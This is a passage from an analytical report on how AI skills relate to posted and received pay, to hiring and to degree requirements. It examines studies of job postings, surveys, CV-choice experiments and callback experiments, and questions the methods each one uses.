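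With the control, the pattern is weaker. A master's degree adds 0.09 in AI postings and 0.12 in ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In AI postings, a bachelor's degree still adds nothing, and a doctorate adds about a third as much as it does in ordinary ones. So doctorates do seem to bring a smaller premium in AI postings, but the evidence that master's degrees do is weak.

Adding the control for experience also removed nearly four-fifths of the AI postings from the sample, because most postings don't state how much experience they require. The coefficients may have risen because the regression accounted for experience, or because employers who specify experience also pay more for degrees. Running the regression without the control on the same 5,542 postings would show which.

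The same figures also give estimates of how much an AI skill adds to posted pay at each degree level. With the experience control, the AI premium is roughly 0.10 lower for postings that ask for a bachelor's degree than for those that state no qualification, 0.03 lower for a master's and 0.24 lower for a doctorate. These differences are approximate because the coefficients come from separate regressions. AI skills seem to add most to posted pay when the employer names no degree, but those postings include senior jobs for which employers take a degree for granted.

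### Which postings state pay

Only 39 percent of the UK postings state pay, and requiring experience data cuts the sample much further. The main regression uses 899,160 of about eleven million postings, or 8 percent. Only about 5,500 of those are AI postings, so the 26 percent premium depends on a very small part of the market.

In Bone and colleagues' data, 31 percent of AI postings state pay, compared with 39 percent of all postings, although they say that AI postings are as likely as others to do so. Only 25 percent of postings in information and communication and 23 percent in finance state pay, compared with 53 percent in health and 49 percent in education, which contradicts their claim that the missing information isn't concentrated in particular industries. Technology and finance have some of the highest shares of AI postings, so the regression misses many of the private-sector jobs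 that people usually associate with AI salaries.

Missing salaries may also affect the result for doctorates. Universities often advertise research jobs on fixed pay scales, while technology companies often leave pay out. AI postings that require a doctorate and state a salary may therefore be disproportionately academic. The industry terms adjust for lower average pay in education, but not for a smaller return to a doctorate there.

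Until recently, most US job postings did not list pay. *The Impact of Pay Transparency in Job Postings on the Labor Market* (Arnold, Quach and Taska, 2025) cites research by Batra, Michaud and Mongey that found the vast majority of US postings gave no wage information. *Do Employers Comply with Pay Transparency Requirements in Job Postings?* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2025) reports that an average of 15 percent of postings listed pay before 2018 and about 53 percent have done so since January 2024. Most postings that list pay give a range, and only about 15 percent of all postings give a single figure.

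New laws explain part of the increase. Colorado began to require employers to state pay in January 2021, and Arnold and colleagues found that the share of its postings with pay rose from about 35 percent to nearly 70 percent. Postings for the best-paid occupations remained the least likely to state pay, perhaps because employers prefer to negotiate those salaries. Liberty Street Economics estimates that in the four places that adopted such laws earliest, about a quarter of the postings they cover still omit pay. The largest firms, which post most AI jobs, were if anything the least likely to state pay before the laws required it.

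Missing salaries can make the measured AI pay premium too small or too large. Suppose half of AI jobs pay $100,000 and half pay $60,000, while all other jobs pay $50,000. The true gap in average pay is 60 percent. If employers state pay for 20 percent of the better-paid AI jobs and 40 percent of the lower-paid ones, the average posted AI salary is about $73,000 and the measured gap is 47 percent. If employers also left out the highest salaries outside AI, the measured gap could instead be too large.

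Trends in posted wages are even harder to interpret, because the postings that state pay in 2025 are a very different group from those that did in 2017. The measured pay premium for AI skills could rise or fall between those years simply because new laws required employers to post salaries they used to keep private.

### Closer comparisons give smaller premiums

Studies of US postings can compare jobs much more closely because they have far more salary data. *The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market*, by Azar, Alekseeva and colleagues, covers postings from 2010 to 2019. AI postings offered 11 percent more than other postings from the same employer, and 5 percent more than other postings with the same job title. Employers with more demand for AI skills also offered higher salaries in their other jobs. A regression that doesn't control for the employer, like the UK one, therefore counts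 some of these employers' generally higher pay as a return to AI skills. Controlling for the employer would be difficult in the UK data, though, because so many postings come from recruitment agencies.

*New Skills, Higher Pay?* (Koll, Li and Tavares, 2026) provides the closest comparison, using 53 million US postings from 2020 to 2024. It examines skills that hardly appeared in postings in 2010 and 2011 but later became more common, and separates AI skills from the rest. It compares postings from the same employer in the same year, adjusting for detailed occupation, county and the total number of skills listed. The last adjustment matters because a long list of skills often signals a senior or complex job. Bone and colleagues did not adjust for the number of skills, although UK AI postings list about three times as many as the average posting.

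On this basis, postings with a new AI skill offered 7.6 percent more. When Koll and colleagues compared only postings in the same industry, occupation, county and year, the premium fell to 4.0 percent.

| New skill in the posting | Same employer and year; separate adjustments for occupation and county | Also the same combination of industry, occupation, county and year |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI skill | 7.6% | 4.0% |
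| Skill for developing AI | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Skill for using AI tools | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Any skill unrelated to AI | 2.8% | 1.6% |

In the strictest comparison, being able to use AI tools adds about as much to posted pay as any other new skill, while developer skills add about four times as much. People without a bachelor's degree may therefore see only the smaller increase if the AI skills spreading to their jobs mostly involve using tools, though Koll and colleagues don't break the results down by education.

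Pay ranges add further uncertainty. Like most researchers, Koll and colleagues used the midpoint of each range, so a job advertised at $80,000 to $200,000 counts as paying $140,000. When they included only postings with a single salary figure, the premium for new skills of all kinds fell from 2.4 to 1.4 percent in the strictest comparison. They suggest that employers who post a single figure may have more uniform pay. Employers may also post wider ranges for jobs with new skills and usually hire near the bottom.

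Commercial estimates are much higher. Lightcast's *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) describes a premium over comparable roles without AI skills, but Lightcast's summary of the report gives a difference of 28 percent, or roughly $18,000 a year, between postings that mention AI skills and postings that don't. This implies a salary of about $64,000 for postings without AI skills, which is close to the average for all US postings with pay in Koll and colleagues' data ($30.28 an hour, or about $63,000 a year). Lightcast therefore seems either to have compared AI postings with the whole market or to have applied an adjusted percentage to the average salary.

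Fortune (2025) reports that Lightcast's premium rises to 43 percent for postings with at least two AI skills. Postings with several AI skills are more likely to be for specialists, so the higher premium doesn't show that learning a second skill raises pay.

PwC reports the highest premium, 62 percent for 2025, up from 57 percent in its previous edition. It too refers to comparable roles. PwC explains the calculation in a note under the chart, not in its methodology appendix. It divided the postings in each sector into those with and without AI skills, calculated the difference in pay, and averaged the differences across 16 sectors. The note mentions no adjustment for occupation, education or experience.

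A sector contains very different jobs. In consumer markets, where PwC's premium is highest at 118 percent, the comparison may be between a retailer's data scientists and its shop assistants. In government and the public sector, the premium is 16 percent. PwC's 62 percent figure is best read as an average pay gap within sectors, more comparable to the UK's raw gap of 75 percent than to its adjusted gap of 26 percent.

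Employment Hero's *AI Skills Now Pay 34% More in the UK* (2026) reports that PwC's estimate of the UK wage premium for AI skills rose from 11 percent in 2024 to 34.2 percent in 2025. Specialist AI postings grew from roughly 112,000 to 180,000 over the same period. With so many new postings, a change in the kinds of AI jobs advertised could account for much of the rise in the premium, even if no employer paid more for the same work.

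| Source | Postings | What the comparison holds constant | AI premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone and colleagues | UK, 2018 to mid-2024 | Nothing | About 75% |
| PwC | 27 countries and territories, 2025 | Sector | 62% |
| Lightcast | US, 2024 | Unclear | 28% |
| Bone and colleagues | UK, 2018–2023 | Year, region, industry, nine occupation groups, degree, experience | 26% |
| Azar and colleagues | US, 2010–2019 | Employer | 11% |
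| Koll and colleagues | US, 2020–2024 | Employer and year, detailed occupation, county, number of skills | 7.6% |
| Azar and colleagues | US, 2010–2019 | Job title | 5% |
| Koll and colleagues | US, 2020–2024 | As above, within the same industry, occupation, county and year | 4.0% |

The countries, years and skill lists differ, so controls don't explain all of the variation. But the range from 75 to 4 percent is too wide to quote a premium without saying what it compares. The smallest figure isn't necessarily the best, because a comparison within the same job title leaves out part of the skill's benefit, such as the higher salary an analyst gets by learning machine learning and becoming a machine learning engineer.

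### Pay that workers receive

Posted pay is an offer, and workers may end up earning more or less. Koll and colleagues cite research showing that Lightcast's posted wages closely follow the average pay of new hires by state, industry and occupation. But posted pay and actual pay can still change by different amounts. Arnold and colleagues found that after Colorado's pay transparency law took effect, posted pay rose by 3.6 percent relative to other states in jobs that had stated it all along, while workers' self-reported earnings rose by 1.3 percent.

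For AI skills, the most direct evidence on received pay comes from a 2021 survey of 46,213 employees in 29 European countries. *Are Artificial Intelligence (AI) Skills a Reward or a Gamble?* (Pouliakas, Santangelo and Dupire, 2025) uses the survey to compare the net hourly pay of people who wrote programs using AI methods, such as machine learning, with that of other programmers. AI programmers earned 7 to 8 percent more than other programmers of the same age, gender and education. Adjusting for occupation, industry and job complexity reduced the difference to 4 to 6 percent. This is close to the stricter US estimates from postings, though it covers only programmers.

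The premium was about 4.5 percent for AI programmers whose highest qualification was from upper-secondary school or a course just above it, and about 8 percent for those with tertiary education. This reverses the UK pattern, where AI skills seemed to add less when employers asked for a degree. The survey records workers' own education rather than what employers chose to mention in a posting, so a graduate in a job that required no degree counts as a graduate in the survey but not in the postings.

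Pouliakas and colleagues also found that 72 percent of AI programmers received some performance-based pay, such as bonuses or stock options, compared with 46 percent of other programmers. Advertised salaries usually leave out such payments, so postings may understate what AI specialists earn.

The survey probably counts too many workers as AI programmers. Nearly 8 percent of workers with at least upper-secondary education were classified that way, which is implausibly high for 2021. The share was only 1.5 percent among people interviewed by telephone. Some online respondents probably misunderstood the question, and wrongly counting them as AI programmers would tend to make the measured premium too small.

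### What evidence would show a causal premium

Even a perfect record of wages wouldn't show that AI skills caused the difference in pay. People who learn machine learning may already be better programmers, more ambitious, or more willing to change employers, and might have earned more anyway.

Koll and colleagues come closest to a causal estimate with postings. They identified breakthrough patents, whose text resembled later patents but not earlier ones. They then used the links between these patents and particular skills to predict which postings would ask for new skills. This method produced substantially larger wage gains than their ordinary comparisons. It assumes that a skill's link to a breakthrough affects pay only by creating demand for new skills, which is doubtful if jobs near the technological frontier also pay more for other reasons, such as higher profits or more demanding work.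 The estimate covers new skills in general, so it does not measure the causal premium for AI skills.

A more convincing study would randomize access to training. If a course in AI skills had more applicants than places, the organizers could draw lots and use tax or payroll records to compare the later earnings of winners and losers. The two groups would then differ only by chance at the start. The comparison should include everyone who won a place, even people who dropped out, because those who finish are likely to differ from those who don't.

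To find out whether the premium depends on education, the organizers could draw lots separately among applicants with and without a bachelor's degree and compare the two effects. But if the premium were 7 percent overall and differed by 3.5 percentage points between two equally large groups, detecting the difference would require about 16 times as many participants as detecting the overall premium.

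Without a lottery to assign training, researchers could follow the same workers for several years before and after they learned AI skills. If their pay was already growing faster than that of similar colleagues before the training, the training probably wasn't the only cause of later gains. Researchers could also link each posting to the payroll record of the person hired, which would show that person's degree and pay.

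A separate question is whether employers offer higher pay because a job requires AI skills. Testing this requires following one employer's postings for the same job title over time. If posted pay rose when the employer added an AI skill, and stayed the same for similar titles where it added none, that would suggest the employer was paying for the skill. The job's duties would also have to stay the same, since employers who add AI skills to a job often change it in other ways.

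## What postings can and cannot show about hiring

An employer can advertise higher pay for AI skills and then hire someone who has none, or hire nobody. A posting shows only what the employer advertised, so researchers need other evidence to find out whom the employer hired, if anyone.

| Step | What the posting records | Where researchers can look instead |
|---|---|---|
| The employer advertises a job | Duties, requirements and sometimes pay | – |
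| People apply | Nothing | Job sites' application records |
| The employer interviews some of them | Nothing | Experiments with job applications |
| The employer makes an offer | Nothing | Employers' own records |
| Someone takes the job | Nothing | Payroll records and online career histories |

The requirements in a posting may not decide who gets the job. *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024), a study by the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School, points out that some postings state the minimum an applicant needs, while others describe an ideal candidate who may not exist. Hiring managers then compare applicants with one another and may treat a degree as a sign of ability even if the posting doesn't ask for one.

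### Postings that lead to no hire

HR Dive reports that nearly a third of US postings don't result in a hire. The figure comes from MyPerfectResume, a résumé company, which subtracted hires from job openings. In June 2025, US employers reported 7.4 million openings and made 5.2 million hires, which left 2.2 million supposedly unfilled.

Subtracting hires from openings doesn't measure unfilled jobs, because openings are counted at one moment and hires are added up over a month. If employers opened 5.2 million jobs every month and filled every one after about 43 days, there would always be 7.4 million openings and 5.2 million hires a month. The method gives its highest figure for 2021, as much as 38 percent according to Entrepreneur's *‘Ghost Job’ Postings Could Be the Reason You’re Not Getting Hired*. Workers were scarce that year, so jobs probably took longer to fill.

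Jobmentis' *Ghost jobs* cites two better estimates. Greenhouse, a hiring software company, reported in 2025 that 18 to 22 percent of each quarter's postings are never filled. Hunter Ng analyzed 270,000 interview reviews on Glassdoor, a site where people rate employers, and put the share as high as 21 percent. Reviews are uncertain evidence, because applicants often don't know whether an employer eventually hired someone else.

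A genuine posting may go unfilled because the employer struggled to find anyone suitable. According to an article by SHRM, a US association of human resources professionals, some employers have already chosen an internal candidate, and others forget to take down an advertisement after filling the job.

Unfilled postings distort the AI share only if they are more or less common among AI postings than among others. Suppose 4.7 percent of bachelor's postings ask for AI skills, and employers fail to fill 30 percent of these but only 20 percent of the others. If each filled posting leads to one hire, AI jobs make up 4.1 percent of hires. No one seems to have published the unfilled rate for AI postings, but Ng found the highest rates in specialized sectors and at employers with 1,001 to 5,000 staff, which suggests that the rate could differ between AI postings and others.

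Trends are harder to interpret because the number of hires per posting can change. Jobmentis reports that it has roughly halved since 2019. If that is also true of AI postings, which rose 134 percent on Indeed between February 2020 and the end of 2025, the number of people hired through them would have risen only about 17 percent (2.34 ÷ 2 = 1.17).

### Who gets hired after employers drop a degree requirement

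Employers have dropped degree requirements from many postings, including some AI postings. To find out whether this changed who they hired, Sigelman and colleagues studied about 11,300 roles, each defined as one occupation at one large employer. They used the career histories of more than 65 million US workers to compare the people hired into these roles before and after the employer dropped the requirement.

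The share of new hires without a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points on average. Graduates still made up more than half of the hires in these roles.

The national effect was tiny because employers had dropped the degree requirement in only 3.6 percent of roles. Sigelman and colleagues estimate that the change led to about 97,000 additional hires of people without degrees in 2023, or roughly one in 800 of the 77 million hires that year.

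The average also hides large differences between employers:

- **Lasting change (37 percent of firms).** These firms, including Walmart, Apple and General Motors, went on hiring more people without degrees.
- **Little or no change (45 percent).** Bank of America, Amazon and Oracle, among others, removed the requirement but continued to hire about the same share of graduates.
- **Temporary change (18 percent).** Firms such as Nike, Uber and Delta Air Lines at first hired more people without degrees, then returned to their earlier pattern.

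The study reports an 18 percent increase for the first group, but it isn't clear whether this means percent or percentage points. A little under half of hires lacked a degree, so an 18 percent increase would be about 8 percentage points. Since this group makes up 37 percent of firms, the overall rise would be about 3 points, close to the reported 3.5. But Sigelman and colleagues also say the overall rise was less than a quarter of what employers could have achieved by matching this group, which fits 18 percentage points better.

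Technology firms were overrepresented among those that changed little. The study doesn't separate AI postings, but its finding about technology firms is a reason for caution about the falling degree requirements in AI postings. Applicants without degrees may be able to apply for more AI jobs without getting many more of them. *The Skillability Index* (Woodyard, Saleh and colleagues, 2026), also from the Burning Glass Institute, reports that most organizations still struggle to put skills-based policies into practice.

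### A choice between two CVs

Experiments can show how employers respond to AI skills when they compare candidates. For *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience through Prolific, an online research platform, in August and September 2025. Each participant saw 10 to 15 pairs of invented CVs for one of three jobs: office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer. Participants chose which candidate in each pair they would rather invite to an interview, making 22,195 choices in total.

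One CV in each pair could show AI skills. There were five versions:

1. No AI skills
2. AI skills that the candidate listed without proof
3. A certificate from LinkedIn Learning
4. A certificate from a university
5. A certificate from a technology company

The skills suited the job. Office assistants listed automated scheduling and reporting, for example, while software engineers listed machine learning and AI-assisted debugging.

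AI skills made participants about 8 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate. Among candidates with no disadvantage in age or education, participants chose those with a company certificate 62 percent of the time. The effect was largest for software engineers, who were chosen about 72 percent of the time when they had a LinkedIn certificate. It was smallest for graphic designers, and some participants said they wanted a designer who could work without AI.

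Participants in the experiment had to choose exactly one candidate from each pair, so the average chance of being chosen was 50 percent by design. A real employer can interview both candidates or neither, so these percentages aren't interview rates. If every recruiter were willing to interview both candidates and used AI skills only to break the tie, the candidate with AI skills would be chosen every time in the experiment but would gain nothing from an employer with room to interview both.

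Participants in the experiment rewarded AI skills even though the job descriptions didn't mention AI. A count of AI postings would have missed this demand.

### Candidates with less education

In some pairs, the candidate who might have AI skills also had less education than the other. For the office assistant job, this candidate had a high school diploma and a vocational certificate, while the other had a bachelor's degree. The job description required only a high school diploma, so both candidates met the minimum, but it listed an associate degree or higher as a preference.

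AI skills helped the less-educated candidates in all three jobs. The largest reported gain was for office assistant candidates with a university AI certificate, whose chance of being chosen was up to 25 percentage points higher than that of similar candidates without AI skills. The table gives the estimates for less-educated candidates as changes in the log-odds of being chosen, each with a standard error of 0.14 or 0.15.

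| AI skills on the CV | Software engineer | Graphic designer | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed without proof | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| LinkedIn certificate | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Company certificate | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| University certificate | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1.02 |

In Stephany and colleagues' estimates, self-reported skills did better than two of the three certificates for office assistants, and better than all three for software engineers. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that certificates, especially university ones, clearly outweigh self-reported skills for less-educated office assistants.

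The university certificate's lead for office assistants could also be due to chance. The two estimates, 1.02 and 0.93, differ by 0.09, with a standard error probably between 0.14 and 0.20. If recruiters would otherwise choose a candidate 35 percent of the time, the estimates imply that they would choose that candidate about 60 percent of the time with the university certificate and 58 percent with the other.

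The Oxford Internet Institute's project web page, *Hire AI*, nevertheless emphasizes certified skills and says that these credentials can help reduce gender-related bias. In the experiment, however, participants were more likely to choose women than men whether or not the women had AI skills, so there was no bias against women for the credentials to reduce.

The experiment also does not show that AI skills can replace a degree in general, because the better-educated candidate never had AI skills. In about half of the pairs where the less-educated candidate had them, the better-educated candidate held another certificate, such as one in project management. If most graduates also learn to use AI, a candidate with AI skills but no degree may lose much of this advantage.

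The participants may be more enthusiastic about AI than most recruiters. About 67 percent used AI tools at work at least weekly. Frequent users chose software engineers with AI skills up to about 75 percent of the time, while those who used AI monthly or less chose candidates with AI skills only slightly more than half the time. When asked directly, 86 percent rated relevant work experience as very or extremely valuable, compared with 63 percent for formal education and 51 percent for AI skills.

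The paper is inconsistent about which countries its sample covers. The abstract mentions the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany, but the main text and the World Economic Forum article mention only the UK and the US. An appendix lists 921 participants in the UK, 729 in the US and 58 in Germany, with no country recorded for 17. The German group is too small to affect the results much.

### Applications to real employers

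Researchers can avoid the artificial choice by applying to real vacancies. Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025), in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, sent 1,185 applications to UK vacancies and randomly chose which résumés listed advanced AI qualifications. As in the recruiter experiment, the employers hadn't asked for these qualifications. Overall, they made no statistically significant difference to the callback rate.

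There were some positive results for particular kinds of jobs, which the economics blog post *Did employers value an AI-related qualification in 2021?* (2026) quotes from the paper:

| Job and response | With AI qualifications | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, interview invitation | 16% | 7% | 0.075 |
| Marketing, any positive response | 24% | 12% | 0.043 |
| Engineering, interview invitation | 10% | 4% | 0.163 |
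| Engineering, any positive response | 20% | 8% | 0.024 |

The blog post warns against reading much into these results, because testing many groups produces some differences by chance. Firpo and colleagues compared two types of response in six kinds of jobs, which makes twelve comparisons. At a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about 0.6 significant results on average. A standard correction for twelve tests would require a p-value below about 0.004, and none of the four results is close to that.

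The engineering result needs particular caution because engineering wasn't in the experiment's registered plan. *Impact of AI Skills on Callback in Job Applications* (Danilov, Firpo and Niemann, 2021), the registration, describes a plan to send 600 applications for jobs in marketing, human resources, and finance and accounting.

The overall result doesn't prove that AI qualifications had no effect. The researchers calculated that 600 applications would let them detect a difference of 9.4 percentage points from a callback rate of 17 percent. With 1,185 applications, the smallest detectable difference falls to nearly 7 points, so the study could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The experiment also took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, and employers may value AI skills more today.

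*Artificial Intelligence Capital and Employment Prospects* (Drydakis, 2024) found a very large effect only a year later. Between August and December 2022, Drydakis's team sent pairs of applications to 1,338 private firms in England for entry-level business jobs. The applicants were real economics graduates from the same university with matching grades and backgrounds. One applicant in each pair had taken a module on AI in business, and the other had taken a similar business module without AI.

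| Firm's response | Number of firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Invited both applicants | 371 | 28% |
| Invited only the applicant with AI training | 329 | 25% |
| Invited only the other applicant | 30 | 2% |
| Invited neither | 608 | 45% |

Fifty-two percent of firms invited the applicant with AI training, and 30 percent invited the applicant without it. Most firms did not choose between the two applicants, since 73 percent invited both or neither. Among the firms that invited only one, 92 percent chose the applicant with AI training.

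The preference came mainly from large firms. At small and medium-sized firms, AI training raised the chance of an interview by about 6 percentage points, and the effect at large firms was about 36 points greater. This fits the evidence from postings, since large employers post most AI jobs.

An effect this large from a single university module is surprising. Only four graduates took part, two men and two women, and in each pair the same person always had the AI training. Any other difference between the two people's applications would count as an effect of AI training. Before the experiment, 85 managers rated sample applications and found no significant difference in overall quality or in business and analytical skills. This suggests the applications were well matched, but it makes it harder to explain why so many firms preferred one of them.

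The paired design may partly explain why the results differ from those of Firpo and colleagues, who sent each employer only one application. A firm that received two similar applications from the same university could easily notice that only one mentioned AI.

Neither study followed applicants as far as a job offer. Drydakis's applicants all had degrees, so his results can't show whether AI skills make up for not having one. The recruiter experiment tested this directly, but only with invented candidates.

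In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), Cui, Dias and Ye studied a freelance job site that gave workers access to an AI writing tool. The tool helped workers tailor their cover letters to the job, but it raised their chance of hearing from an employer by only 0.38 percentage points, from a base of about 7 percent. The researchers call this result suggestive rather than robust. Their study measured the effect of using AI to apply for a job, while the other experiments tested the value of AI skills for doing the job.

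### AI and the total number of postings

Even if AI skills help individual applicants, employers that adopt AI could still hire fewer people overall. Liu and Webber tested whether firms that ask for AI skills later advertise fewer jobs. For each firm and month from September 2023 to November 2025, they estimated:

log(new postings) = b × earlier AI share + firm + month + error

The firm term compares each firm with itself at other times, and the month term removes changes that affect the whole economy. The AI share was measured 1, 3, 6 or 12 months earlier.

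| Time since AI share was measured | Estimate of *b*, all firms | Implied change in postings at the average AI share of 1.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.082 | +0.13% |
| 3 months | 0.056 | +0.09% |
| 6 months | 0.028 | +0.04% |
| 12 months | −0.0002 | About zero |

Firms didn't advertise fewer jobs after asking for AI skills. A firm that normally posts 1,000 jobs a month would post about one more in the month after the share of its postings asking for AI skills rose from zero to the average. Liu and Webber treat this as no effect and don't claim that asking for AI skills caused the increase. Growing firms may be more likely to invest in AI.

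The test would miss a firm that used AI to replace workers without asking applicants for AI skills. The data also seem to leave out months in which a firm posted no jobs, since the average firm appears in only about 7 of the 27 months. If so, a firm that stopped advertising jobs would drop out of the data instead of counting as a decline.

Liu and Webber also compared industries, using a Census Bureau survey of how many businesses use AI. They again found no clear decline in postings, but these estimates are much less precise. At the average adoption rate of about 10 percent, the six-month estimate is compatible with anything from a 4 percent fall to a 3 percent rise.

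The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) instead classifies jobs by their occupation's exposure to AI, so it also covers jobs whose postings never mention AI. Its exposure scores come from the AI company Anthropic and depend on whether AI could do an occupation's tasks, whether people use AI for them, and whether that use automates the work. The researchers compared postings for more and less exposed occupations from 2018 to 2025 and measured how the gap between them changed relative to the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release.

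Postings for exposed occupations fell relative to postings for other occupations, but the decline began before 2022 and leveled off after 2023. If ChatGPT had caused employers to cut back, the gap should have been stable before its release and widened afterward. The New York Fed concludes that AI may have contributed to the slowdown in hiring but wasn't its main cause. The earlier decline also makes a smaller effect hard to detect, because nobody knows how these occupations would have fared without AI. If their postings would otherwise have recovered after 2023, AI could have reduced demand somewhat even though the gap stayed stable.

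The researchers also found no clear difference between junior and senior postings within the exposed occupations. They mention other research that found a larger decline in the number of young workers in such occupations after ChatGPT's release. Both findings could be correct if employers advertise the same ratio of junior to senior jobs as before but fill fewer of the junior ones, or choose more experienced applicants for them.

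Exposure scores for whole occupations can also miss changes within jobs. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used a language model to score the tasks described in 9.4 million US postings from 2021 to mid-2025. From the third quarter of 2023, postings became less exposed to generative AI. About 52 percent of this decline came from employers advertising a different mix of jobs, and 39 percent came from changes in the tasks listed for similar jobs. The rest came from the two changes occurring together. Some employers may have rewritten their advertisements without changing the work, and postings alone can't show whether they did.

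None of these studies measures hires or separates postings by degree level. If a company replaced 100 postings for bachelor's graduates with 100 for high school graduates, Liu and Webber would record no change. The New York Fed would record a change only if the new jobs were in occupations with different AI exposure, and its results still wouldn't show that the education requirement had changed.

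Cao (2025), in *Essays on Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Labor Market Outcomes*, comes closer to measuring hiring by linking AI postings to employment in US states from 2012 to 2021. When the AI share of a state's postings was one percentage point higher, AI-intensive professional occupations employed 56 more people per 100,000 residents, relative to low-skilled occupations. A growing technology industry could have increased both the AI share and employment, so this doesn't show that the postings led to the jobs. Cao also groups workers by the tasks in their occupations, so her results can't show how many of the additional workers had a degree.
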